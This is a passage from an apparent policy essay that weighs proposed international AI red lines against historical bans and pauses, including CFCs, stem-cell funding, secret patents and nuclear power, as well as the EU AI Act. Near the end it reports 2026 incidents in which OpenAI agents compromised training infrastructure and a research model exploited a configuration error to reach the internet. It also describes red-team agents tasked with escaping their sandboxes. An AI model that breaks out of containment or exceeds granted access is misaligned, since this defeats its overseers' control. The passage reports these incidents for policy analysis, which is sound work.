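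Vetted access requires somebody to decide who qualifies, a drawback the table leaves out. A well-known company can get access quickly after a well-publicised attack, while a freelance researcher, or a hospital in a country where the developer has no office, may wait much longer. Delangue wrote in July that all defenders needed more powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". If a treaty made vetted access the only lawful route to the best defensive tools, and left the vetting to the developers, a few mostly American companies would decide which foreign institutions could have them. Common criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that problem but add administrative work.

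### Amodei's ban and the wording of the weapons line

Amodei proposed an agreement against AI-made biological weapons to the Security Council as part of one of his three suggestions, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). The agreement would ban an act, so researchers who study viruses would lose almost nothing. On its own it would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method and requires them to stop people on their territory from doing so. A new agreement could bring in states that never joined the convention, remove any doubt that the ban covers work done with AI, and give governments something to build on. It would not deter a terrorist who is already willing to commit mass murder.

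The rest of Amodei's programme might do more. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he also called for common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. These measures would apply to developers before anyone makes a weapon, and would cost them money. Unlike the ban on the act, they also raise the question of what happens to a useful model that fails the test. Anthropic says it already tests every model for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, so a common standard would probably require less change from Anthropic than from a competitor that does no such tests.

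At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios argued against a global regulatory scheme, saying "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". This is a fair objection to fixing technical thresholds in a treaty now, but a weak one to Amodei's ban. Governments understand well enough what a biological weapon is, and they can forbid people to make one with AI without knowing how the AI works.

Some supporters of red lines have doubts about more loosely worded weapons lines. After the Global Call's launch, one of its organisers said in an online debate that the campaign had not been advocating a rule proposed at the Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to prohibited weapons. The organiser thought that some possible red lines were useless and that some wordings might do more harm than good. A critic replied that existing models had arguably already crossed the campaign's own weapons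 line.

The criticism of the formula is sound. Search engines and chemistry tutors both lower the barriers to chemical weapons a little, so a rule with the word "never" and no minimum amount of help would forbid them. The campaign's own word, "facilitate", has the same defect. Negotiators could narrow the wording by stating whom the system must not help, with which weapons, and by how much compared with what that person could do using books and the internet. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it has doubled the risk but contributed very little, while a rise to 1 in 10 would be alarming. Such changes are difficult to measure because testers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a real weapon and have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert judgement.

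The campaign's FAQ says that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, started a list of possible misuses of AI in a March 2026 report. A red line based on such a list could forbid help with particular steps in making a weapon while still allowing toxicity prediction. The list would need regular updates, and a public version would have to avoid revealing which steps matter most.

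## Bans that were followed by substitute inventions

The wording of a red line determines what developers could still build on the day it took effect. But a ban can also prompt people to look for other ways to get the same benefit, which economists call induced innovation. If that happened with AI, the long-run loss would be smaller than the immediate one, and the innovation objection would overstate the loss from a red line. Most of the evidence comes from rules on pollution and toxic chemicals.

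### How a ban redirects research

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it or replace it. A ban is the extreme case. If a government bans a refrigerant, a better way of making it becomes almost worthless, but people still want cold food, so whoever develops a substitute can expect large sales. Companies move chemists and money to the alternatives, and their discoveries make the alternatives cheaper, which attracts more users and research.

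Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built a model of this process. Their economy can use clean or dirty technology, and each scientist works on whichever promises more profit. High prices draw research towards the technology that lags behind. A large market and a large stock of earlier inventions draw it towards the one that leads. If a scientist is equally likely to succeed with either, the combined effect is roughly

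R = (C / D)^((1 − a)(e − 1)).

R is the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research, C and D are the productivities of the clean and dirty technologies, and a is the weight of machines in production. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how readily users switch between the two products. If the relative price of the dirty product rises by 1 per cent, its use relative to the clean one falls by e per cent.

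If a = 1/3 and e = 4, the exponent is 2, so when the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, research on it earns a quarter as much. Scientists therefore stay with the dirty technology, which pulls further ahead. A large enough tax or subsidy reverses this, and once the clean technology has caught up, research on it continues without government help.

That result depends on e. When e is at least 1/(1 − a), or 1.5 in this example, a temporary push is enough if the environment is still in good condition. When e is between 1 and 1.5, research moves to the clean technology but dirty production keeps growing beside it, so the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, each technology depends on the other, and only an end to long-run growth prevents disaster. In the model, temporary regulation is therefore enough only where the substitute can do nearly everything the original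 did.

Even good substitutes take time to catch up. Suppose research improves a technology by 10 per cent per period, and the dirty technology starts out twice as productive as its clean substitute. An economy that switches to the clean one then needs four periods to reach the output it would have reached in one period with the dirty one. If the dirty technology starts out four times as productive, it needs eight. Delaying the switch makes the catch-up longer, because the gap widens in the meantime.

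Acemoglu and colleagues modelled taxes and subsidies, which let factories keep using dirty technology during the transition. An immediate ban would be much harsher. In the example with a twofold gap, it would cut output by about 55 per cent at first, because everyone would have to use the worse technology. The model also has a fixed number of scientists who must work on one technology or the other, so it can't show whether a ban would drive some of them out of the field.

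### The Montreal Protocol

The best-measured case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable, non-flammable chemicals that were used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Under the protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, with looser terms for developing countries, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 made the cut a complete ban. Production and consumption fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

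In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested whether the treaty increased research on replacements. She listed the 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates and searched for all their names in 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles. At least one of the molecules appeared in 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

Research might have grown after 1987 for other reasons, so Dugoua used hazardous air pollutants, a category that includes benzene and formaldehyde, as a comparison group. These chemicals have similar industrial uses to the CFC substitutes but no connection with ozone. She picked the 28 whose earlier research trends were most like those of the substitutes, then compared how much research on each group changed after the treaty.

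Between 1988 and 1992, the average substitute gained about 21 more patents a year than the comparison chemicals, an increase of almost 400 per cent from a base of 5.4. Scientific articles rose by 576 per cent. About 40 per cent of the patents mention several substitutes, and these figures count such patents more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as a single unit and compared them with a weighted mix of pollutants that had followed the same path before the treaty. By that method, patents rose by about 135 per cent and articles by 177 per cent. These lower estimates are safer to rely on and still large. Dugoua published the study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

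Dugoua found it only partly true that industry already had substitutes, which some writers give as the reason for the treaty's success. Chemists had known most of the molecules on paper or in the laboratory for decades, and companies already produced two of them. But nobody had shown that the most promising ones were safe, or worked out how to make them cheaply on a large scale and adapt existing equipment to them. Some manufacturers started that work in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

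Dugoua found that patent applications rose gradually over several years after the treaty. If companies had finished the research in secret and waited for the treaty before filing, applications would have surged in the first few months. The American manufacturers DuPont and Allied did file some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a head start on a few technologies.

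To test whether public alarm about the ozone hole, rather than the Montreal Protocol, drove the research, Dugoua looked at six substitutes whose uses consumers never see, such as industrial cleaning. Patents rose sharply for almost all of them. Her estimates cover everything governments did after 1987, including later amendments and national laws, so they measure the combined effect of those actions rather than the effect of the original protocol alone.

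When the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, research on the 14 molecules did not increase, because manufacturers could switch to existing alternatives such as pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. A ban leads to inventions when a replacement is feasible but not yet developed. Of the 566 firms that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 per cent of the patents.

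Dugoua concludes that a modest but binding treaty can make a stricter one possible. The first cuts forced companies to experiment, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts, and governments then agreed to a ban they had been unable to negotiate in 1987. The process began even more cautiously with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes, mainly committed its members to research and left binding restrictions to later protocols.

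### When the substitute is also harmful

Hydrofluorocarbons, which were among the replacements for CFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed to cut their use too, in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Roger (2025), in *Estimating Technological Gains and Losses from Environmental Regulation*, studied the amendment's effect on patents through the fees that owners pay to keep them in force. An owner who keeps paying presumably thinks the patent is worth more than the fee. Roger estimates average private gains of up to €40,000 per cohort of patents and no losses. This small gain went to patent holders, so it doesn't show whether people who buy air conditioners were better off.

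The Stockholm Convention, which came into force in 2004, banned or restricted 12 toxic, long-lasting chemicals, including the insecticide DDT. In *Rethinking Directed Technical Change*, Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues (2025) report that the number of "regrettable" patents then rose by about 150 per cent compared with a control group. They call a patent regrettable if it contains none of the 12 chemicals but does contain something comparably persistent and toxic. To find these patents, they identified 283 chemicals with structures and functions similar to the 12 and used 34 computer models to predict whether the compounds in the related patents were dangerous.

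The convention may therefore have encouraged companies to move to close relatives of the chemicals it banned. The study provides weaker evidence on whether they did so instead of inventing safer products, because its control group consists of patents for safer products in unrelated technical fields, and the total number of patents for safer products also grew. The toxicity ratings are software predictions, although Biggi and colleagues used only those that the software marked as highly reliable.

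European chemicals law seems to have worked better. *Steering responsible innovation* (Biggi, 2024) examined European patents from 1990 to 2016 and found that they became more novel and less toxic after the European Union introduced its list of "substances of very high concern". *Risk, precaution, and regulation in chemical search and innovation* attributes a 23 per cent rise in the number of new compounds per patent to the same body of law. The EU lists chemicals for hazards such as causing cancer, so a manufacturer that switches to an equally dangerous related chemical can expect that one to be listed too. This may explain the contrast with the Stockholm treaty. The comparison is imperfect, because the treaty also allows its members to add chemicals, and the studies measured different things.

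### The Porter hypothesis

Some economists go further and argue that well-designed regulation can pay for itself, an idea known as the Porter hypothesis after the business scholar Michael Porter. The weak version holds that environmental rules lead to innovation. The strong version holds that this innovation raises productivity or competitiveness, sometimes enough to offset the whole cost of compliance. The evidence so far is inconclusive, according to an OECD review.

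*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications to test the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that environmental regulation can make firms and countries more competitive. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for firms or industries. That would make sense if new firms benefited from rules that hurt old ones, but a company that loses its product can be worse off even if the country gains.

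The evidence is stronger for the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that regulation can spur innovation. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024) pooled 58 papers and found that regulation generally increased environmental innovation. It also supported the view that flexible rules, which set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it, work best. A red line could be flexible in this sense if it required operators to be able to stop a system but let them choose the method.

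Cause and effect are hard to separate in this research. Governments may regulate more strictly where industry already has a solution, which makes the rule appear to have caused the invention. *Investigating environmental regulation effects on technological innovation*, an analysis of 1,276 estimates from 49 studies, found that failing to account for such problems helps explain why results differ. The choice of cases also matters. Researchers study the Montreal Protocol partly because it succeeded, and a ban that produced no substitutes leaves few patents to count.

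Patents are also a poor measure of welfare. A company may spend ten years and a great deal of money, and file hundreds of patents, to replace a banned refrigerant with one that cools no better. The benefit of the Montreal Protocol is the protection of the ozone layer, and the patents partly reflect the work needed to achieve it.

Some of the new research probably replaced other work. If a chemist moves from medicines to refrigerants, the count of refrigerant patents rises, but it doesn't show the medicine the chemist would have developed. Dugoua found that 75 per cent of those holding patents on CFC substitutes had never patented on the comparison pollutants, so most of them could not have moved researchers directly from those pollutants to CFC substitutes. This makes her estimate more credible, but it doesn't establish that total innovation increased.

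### What could replace a forbidden AI system

Chemists could replace CFCs because they could separate the chemicals' useful properties from their harmful ones. The chlorine damaged the ozone layer, and a similar molecule with hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine could still cool a refrigerator. AI red lines would likewise lead to the loss of fewer benefits if developers could respond by inventing systems that kept the useful capabilities without the harmful ones.

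The replacement could be a controllable system, with much the same abilities as the forbidden one but under its operator's control. It could be a narrow system that does one job, such as reading scans or analysing DNA, as Evo 2 does. Or it could be a verifiable system, whose developer can give outsiders evidence that it stays within the red line. How well each of these could replace the forbidden system depends on the red line in question.

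| Red line | Possible lawful substitute | What users might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Copies that the operator's own software starts and limits | Almost nothing |
| Termination | Agents that record their passwords and scheduled tasks, so that an operator can stop everything | Some speed, and perhaps open-weight models |
| Self-improvement | Automated research that people review in batches | Much of the speed |
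| Weapons of mass destruction | Models trained without hazardous data, or vetted access | Help with the excluded subjects, or access for those who fail the vetting |
| Cyberattack | Vetted access to tools that find flaws | Tools for defenders outside the vetted group |

The self-replication line resembles the American ban on CFC spray cans. Developers already have a substitute, so the line would be easy to obey and would probably lead to few inventions. The termination line is more like the case of CFCs in refrigeration in 1987. Engineers know broadly what a reliable stop mechanism needs, but they would have to make it work across several companies' systems, and a binding rule would give them a reason to do so.

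Substitutes are harder to find for self-improvement, because the speed that makes automated research valuable is also much of the danger. A slower process is therefore a weak substitute. Finding software flaws poses the same difficulty, and neither case has an obvious equivalent to replacing chlorine with hydrogen in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol therefore supports the case for red lines mainly where that case was already strong.

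Narrow systems could replace a banned general one for some customers but not others. A hospital that needs help reading scans may do as well with a specialised model. A company that wants one agent to research a market, write software and answer customers would instead need several tools, and people to connect them.

If the lawful systems became good enough, countries outside a treaty might adopt them too. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues modeled two groups of countries and found that regulation in the richer group alone might prevent a global disaster if the substitutes were good enough. This partly answers the American worry about rivals who ignore limits. But good substitutes would not deter a government that specifically wanted something the treaty forbids, such as an offensive cyberweapon.

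### Banning a property or a substance

The Montreal Protocol listed specific substances, such as CFC-12, which a laboratory can test for. Most proposed red lines on AI behaviour instead forbid a property, such as being impossible to shut down, whatever design produces it. Forbidding the property makes regrettable substitutes less likely. If a treaty banned only models that update their own parameters as they run, a developer could have the model train a successor instead and get much the same result. The IDAIS wording prohibits this too because it covers successors, much as a chemicals law based on hazards can cover close relatives of a banned insecticide.

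But a company has to know whether its product has the forbidden property. In 1987, a refrigerant maker could look up the list. An AI developer would need a test for whether a system can escape its operator's control, and a system that passes in the laboratory may behave differently elsewhere. A ban on a property therefore makes research into testing and verification more valuable. If that research succeeds, developers can prove that their products are lawful and sell them. If it fails, and developers bear the burden of proof, they have no lawful substitute to work on instead.

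The Montreal Protocol also let companies adjust gradually, starting with a partial cut and giving them eleven years to make it. A rule that a system must never do something can't be phased in that way. Governments could imitate the schedule by starting with a high capability threshold and lowering it as safeguards improve, but campaigners who think the first violation could be catastrophic would object to starting high. Companies also expected governments to enforce the protocol, partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The manufacturers' decision to abandon their research in 1981 suggests that a voluntary or unverifiable red line would do little to encourage substitutes.

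None of these studies covers AI, and there is no international red line in force whose effect anyone could measure. National bans on particular uses could supply dates for a before-and-after comparison like Dugoua's, but the comparison would be harder to make. A computer can search for HCFC-22 under all 39 of its other names, but "controllable AI" has no agreed list of names, and researchers could relabel existing work to attract money. Patents would also be a less complete record, because an AI developer can keep its methods on its own servers, whereas chemical companies patent because competitors can analyse a product and copy it. A convincing study would have to choose the substitute technologies before the ban, follow papers and working products as well as patents, and check whether research on other AI topics fell at the same time.

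## Restrictions that set back research or an industry

Some restrictions have done more lasting damage to research than the Montreal Protocol did. The best evidence comes from two studies of American policy, one on stem-cell funding and one on wartime patents. Critics of AI regulation more often cite nuclear power, but it is much harder to tell how much of the damage to that industry came from safety rules.

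### Stem-cell funding

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of cell in the body. The cells came from embryos, so American politicians disagreed over whether taxpayers should fund the research. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for work on existing cell lines (stocks of cells that renew themselves), but not for creating or studying new ones. He put no limit on private or state money, so the policy was far milder than a ban.

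In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the policy's effect by comparing citations to 16 early articles on the cells with citations to 51 articles on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but no policy restricted RNA interference, and a laboratory could not easily switch from one field to the other.

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose the ratio of American to foreign papers falls from 1 to 0.5 in stem-cell research and from 1 to 0.8 in RNA interference. The estimated effect of the policy is then 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, a loss of 37.5 per cent.

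By this method, American research on the cells was 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The figures compare the United States with other countries, so they don't measure how much research was lost worldwide.

The recovery was uneven. At the top 25 American universities, output fell by about 33 per cent on average and almost fully recovered after 2003. Elsewhere in the country it fell by 46 per cent and had not fully recovered by 2007. Leading universities could replace federal money with private donations. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and kept this work physically separate from federally funded research. The institute had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Americans with foreign co-authors also did better, and their output fell only in 2001.

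The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the policy had increased stem-cell research worldwide by prompting states, companies and charities to fund it. Furman and colleagues' results fit the claim about private funding. State funding explains less of the rebound, since New Jersey awarded the first state grants only in December 2005.

The timing suggests that uncertainty caused some of the harm. American output was already down by 51 per cent in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only in August and a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Scientists had expected generous funding until the 2000 election, and the new administration then froze their grant applications while it decided on a policy. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have discouraged research.

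The recovery is only partly reassuring about red lines. Scientists worked around the policy by using private money and foreign partners. A ban would rule out the private money, and an international ban would rule out the foreign partners too.

### Secret patents

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could suspend a patent application and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if publication might harm national defence. Inventors had no right of appeal. The office issued more than 11,000 of these secrecy orders, covering about 1 in 25 applications, and lifted nearly all of them in November 1945.

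Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, examined firms that had patented before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order. He compared how their patenting changed after the war, depending on the share of their wartime applications that had become secret. In 1946–50, a firm whose applications in a given technology had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in it than a firm with almost no secret applications. For firms with fewer than 20 earlier patents, the gap was 67 points, and it was still 40 points in 1956–60. The effect was not statistically significant for larger firms or for contractors to the government's wartime research office, who had a customer for secret inventions.

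The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. The catalogues included about 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents, but the 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none from secret patents. This difference had disappeared by 1949.

Most secrecy orders ended on the same day, so patents filed in 1940 stayed secret much longer than those filed in 1945. Gross used this difference to study how secrecy affected later inventions. Outside the government programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after he allowed for differences between ordinary patents from the two years. The missing citations would mostly have come from inventions filed three or four years after the original. Long secrecy therefore seems to have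 delayed follow-up work without suppressing the ideas permanently.

Patent records cannot show for certain whether firms invented less or just stopped patenting. Gross thinks the evidence points to less research, because the drop in patenting was concentrated among small firms, and large firms would be more likely to change their patenting strategy. The effect on American invention as a whole is unclear, since the technologies with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war. The orders do seem to have kept inventions secret, because new technical words from the secret patents became common in books and other patents only after the patent office lifted the orders.

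Unlike a secrecy order, most AI red lines would restrict systems rather than information. The study is therefore most relevant to the weapons and cyber lines, which governments might enforce by forbidding developers to publish their methods.

### Nuclear power

In New Delhi, Kratsios called nuclear power a foundation for abundance that people had "abandoned and left unrealized". In *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, Russell draws the opposite lesson, that safety has to come first.

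Building nuclear plants in the United States became far more expensive, and construction of new ones stopped for a long time after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The country never banned nuclear power, though, and still generates more of it than any other. Kratsios's argument depends on how much of the extra cost came from safety rules.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs rose by about 115 per cent with each doubling of total capacity. Even building the same reactor design repeatedly did not make it cheaper. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987.

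Readers have drawn different conclusions from that study. IFP, an American think tank, cites the 72 per cent figure to argue that growing regulation made plants harder to build. Van Doren, in *Nuclear Power*, blames falling productivity in putting materials in place. MIT News, reporting on the university's own research, says changes in safety regulation were only one of many causes.

The 72 per cent figure can't settle the matter because it shows only what the money was spent on, not why. An engineer's salary, for example, is an indirect cost whether she is responding to a new rule or correcting a colleague's mistake. In 1988, a federal cost database listed several causes, including new safety rules, companies' reactions to them, constantly changing designs, inflexible quality checks and low morale. Eash-Gates and colleagues found little quantitative evidence on how much each contributed.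 They found that the cost of the containment building, which encloses the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules caused only part of the increase.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that attributes part of the overruns to the regulator. It compares cost estimates for a typical American plant of 1987 and a well-run one. The well-run plant took 72 months to build instead of 98 and cost 42 per cent less before interest. Both were under the same regulator, so strict rules alone cannot explain the gap.

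In the model, rework accounts for 47.7 per cent of the typical plant's extra cost, and the regulator is responsible for 36.1 per cent of that, or about 17 per cent of the total. The 17 per cent excludes any lost productivity and extra interest that the regulator may also have caused. It also depends heavily on assumptions by Forsyth and colleagues, who themselves chose the skill levels of the designers and builders and assumed that the regulator caused all the rework that resulted from incomplete designs.

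Comparisons between countries have not settled the question either. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire reports in *Breakthrough’s Nuclear Cost Paper Most Downloaded of the Year at Energy Policy* (2016) that costs rose in the United States and France but fell in South Korea. This suggests that nuclear technology does not inevitably become more expensive to build. However, Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that independently verified figures from South Korea are largely missing.

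Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused Lovering's team of using data selectively and relying on "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. The omission matters for Kratsios's argument because delay, which increases interest, is one of the main ways a regulator can add to costs. At 8 per cent interest, with spending spread evenly, a plant costs about 28 per cent more than its overnight price if it takes six years to build, and about 68 per cent more if it takes twelve.

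Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues also thought that the costs Lovering's team chose to study supported narrower conclusions than the team claimed. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics were confusing trends in actual costs with the gap between estimated and final costs. Whichever side is right, a national cost trend does not show how much safety rules contributed to it.

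Safety rules probably made American nuclear plants considerably more expensive, especially when the regulator ordered design changes halfway through construction. But the evidence does not show that the rules were the main cause, and the effects of fear of the technology are even harder to separate from those of a real accident. Russell's version is also incomplete, because knowing how to prevent an explosion did not settle how much more safety to require. Nuclear regulation is more like requiring every AI developer to prove that its system is safe than like banning a few behaviours.

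### The pause in genetic engineering

Proponents of red lines can point to a pause in genetic research that did little visible damage. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried mainly about giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from animal viruses. Scientists generally complied, and in February 1975 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions that matched the risk.

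The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976. The biotechnology company Genentech opened the same year and announced in 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin. Regulators approved the product in 1982. The pause did not stop the field from growing.

The pause in recombinant DNA research may still have slowed growth. Without it, insulin might have arrived several months earlier. Furman and colleagues could compare stem cells with RNA interference, but recombinant DNA has no obvious comparison. The pause might also have helped the industry by persuading Congress that stricter laws were unnecessary. The field had a powerful new technique and eager investors, so it could have flourished under many different policies. The case shows that rapid growth can follow a pause, but not that the pause caused the growth or did no harm.

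### What made some restrictions more costly

The most obvious difference between the cases is how much each restriction covered. Berg's group asked scientists to postpone a few kinds of experiment, while nuclear safety rules applied to every plant. Secrecy orders were rare overall but covered 71 per cent of cryptography patents in the worst year, which left firms in that field with few other projects.

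Gross provides the best evidence on duration, because he compared long and short secrecy under the same policy. AI red lines are meant to be permanent, so their duration is a greater drawback than that of any of the earlier restrictions. A review clause would help if a line proved unnecessary, although proponents would worry that governments might use it to weaken the line.

Uncertainty about a rule's scope can do damage before the rule takes effect, as it did to American stem-cell research in 2001. Nuclear builders started work under one set of rules and had to finish under another. AI developers would face these risks if governments announced a red line years before defining it, or changed the definition during a long training run.

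Substitutes include other funders and customers as well as other technologies. Donors kept Harvard's stem-cell research going, and government contracts protected some firms from the effects of secrecy. In both cases, the organisations with the fewest alternatives suffered most.

A country that restricts research while its rivals continue falls behind, but the world may still get the discoveries. For example, President George W. Bush's limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research did not stop such research in Britain, Israel or Singapore. A treaty that every country obeys protects each one's competitive position, but if the forbidden research was valuable, everyone loses its benefits.

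These cases give a rough way to compare the proposed red lines, but they are too few and too different to show how much weight each feature deserves.

| Red line | Breadth | Duration | Uncertainty about scope | Substitutes | Would rivals comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Narrow if operators can approve copies in advance | Permanent | Moderate, over what counts as authorization | Good | Probably, since an escaped system also threatens its owner |
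| Termination | All agents, but only one requirement | Permanent, though a product can go on sale once it complies | High for open-weight models | Good on a developer's own servers, poor for downloaded models | Probably |
| Self-improvement | Broad, since it affects much of frontier research | Permanent, or until developers can show it is safe | High, over "significantly" and authorization | Poor, because slower research loses much of the benefit | Doubtful, since cheating is valuable and easy to hide |
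| Weapons of mass destruction | Narrow for acts, broad for capabilities | Permanent | High until the text says how much help counts | Fair, through vetted access | Probably for help to strangers, less surely for secret state programmes |
| Cyberattack | Narrow for uncontrolled release, broad for possession | Permanent | Moderate, over "uncontrolled" | Fair, through vetted access | Doubtful, since governments want these tools |

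The red line on self-improvement does badly on all five features, so the stem-cell and nuclear cases are most worrying for it. The self-replication line looks much more like the 1974 pause, except in its duration. A weapons line could resemble either, depending on whether it forbids a few acts or every model with dangerous knowledge.

The campaign's six use lines would mostly do less harm to research. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions affects almost no civilian work, and a chatbot can comply with the ban on passing for a human by disclosing that it is an AI. The scope of the line on mass manipulation is less certain, because the same skill can persuade people to buy a product or give up smoking. The scope of the IDAIS lines on deception and power-seeking is the least certain.

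Negotiators could reduce some of these setbacks without weakening the prohibitions. They could publish the definitions and tests before a red line takes effect, and judge each training run by the tests in force when it began unless new evidence revealed a serious danger. That would spare developers most changes of the kind that nuclear builders faced halfway through construction.

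## What bans and pauses on AI have cost so far

Stem cells, secret patents and nuclear plants are only analogies for AI, but the AI industry also has its own short record of bans and pauses. A European law has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work several times in 2026.

### The European bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025. Two of the bans cover AI that seriously harms people by covertly manipulating them, or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty. The article also bans social scoring and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Companies may not read emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons, infer traits such as race or religion from biometric data, or build face recognition databases by collecting faces in bulk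 from the internet. Police may use live face recognition in public only in a few listed cases, such as a search for a kidnap victim. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

No published study appears to have measured how the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act affected products, investment or research, and nobody seems to have counted the products companies withdrew. Some of the banned practices were already illegal. In 2022, for example, regulators in Italy and France each fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million under data-protection law for collecting images of faces in bulk. It would therefore be hard to separate the effect of Article 5 from that of the older rules.

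Workplace emotion recognition might allow a cleaner test, because companies may still sell similar software for uses such as market research. A study could compare investment in the two markets before and after the ban took effect in February 2025. But if a supplier moved from the banned market to the permitted one with much the same product, the ban would have changed its customers more than its technology.

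Industry's complaints about the Act mostly concern its wider duties. In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They did not ask the EU to lift the bans. Lawmakers later granted part of the request in an amending law that postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026 and are too new for anyone to have measured their effects.

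Lawmakers evidently did not see the bans as the main burden on industry. That is mildly encouraging for the campaign's red lines on how AI is used, which, like the bans, cover social scoring and the sexual abuse of children. It is not evidence about the red lines on how AI behaves, because Article 5 does not mention self-replication, self-improvement or shutdown, and the Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.

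### OpenAI's stops, July to October

OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July 2026 after finding that its agents had compromised it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level. The company used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

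Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Outsiders can't work out how long the delay was because the original release date was unclear, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted.

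The September pause was wider, covering reinforcement learning and OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used some of that time productively by setting teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found several unknown flaws. During the exercise the company also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses, and its maintainers released a corrected version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted without internet access.

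OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against unauthorized behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt may still be in effect, since neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune mentioned a new release date when reporting the October restart. It probably has the most direct commercial cost of the three, because OpenAI had a product ready to sell, but the company has not published an estimate.

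### Anthropic's freezes and its late training run

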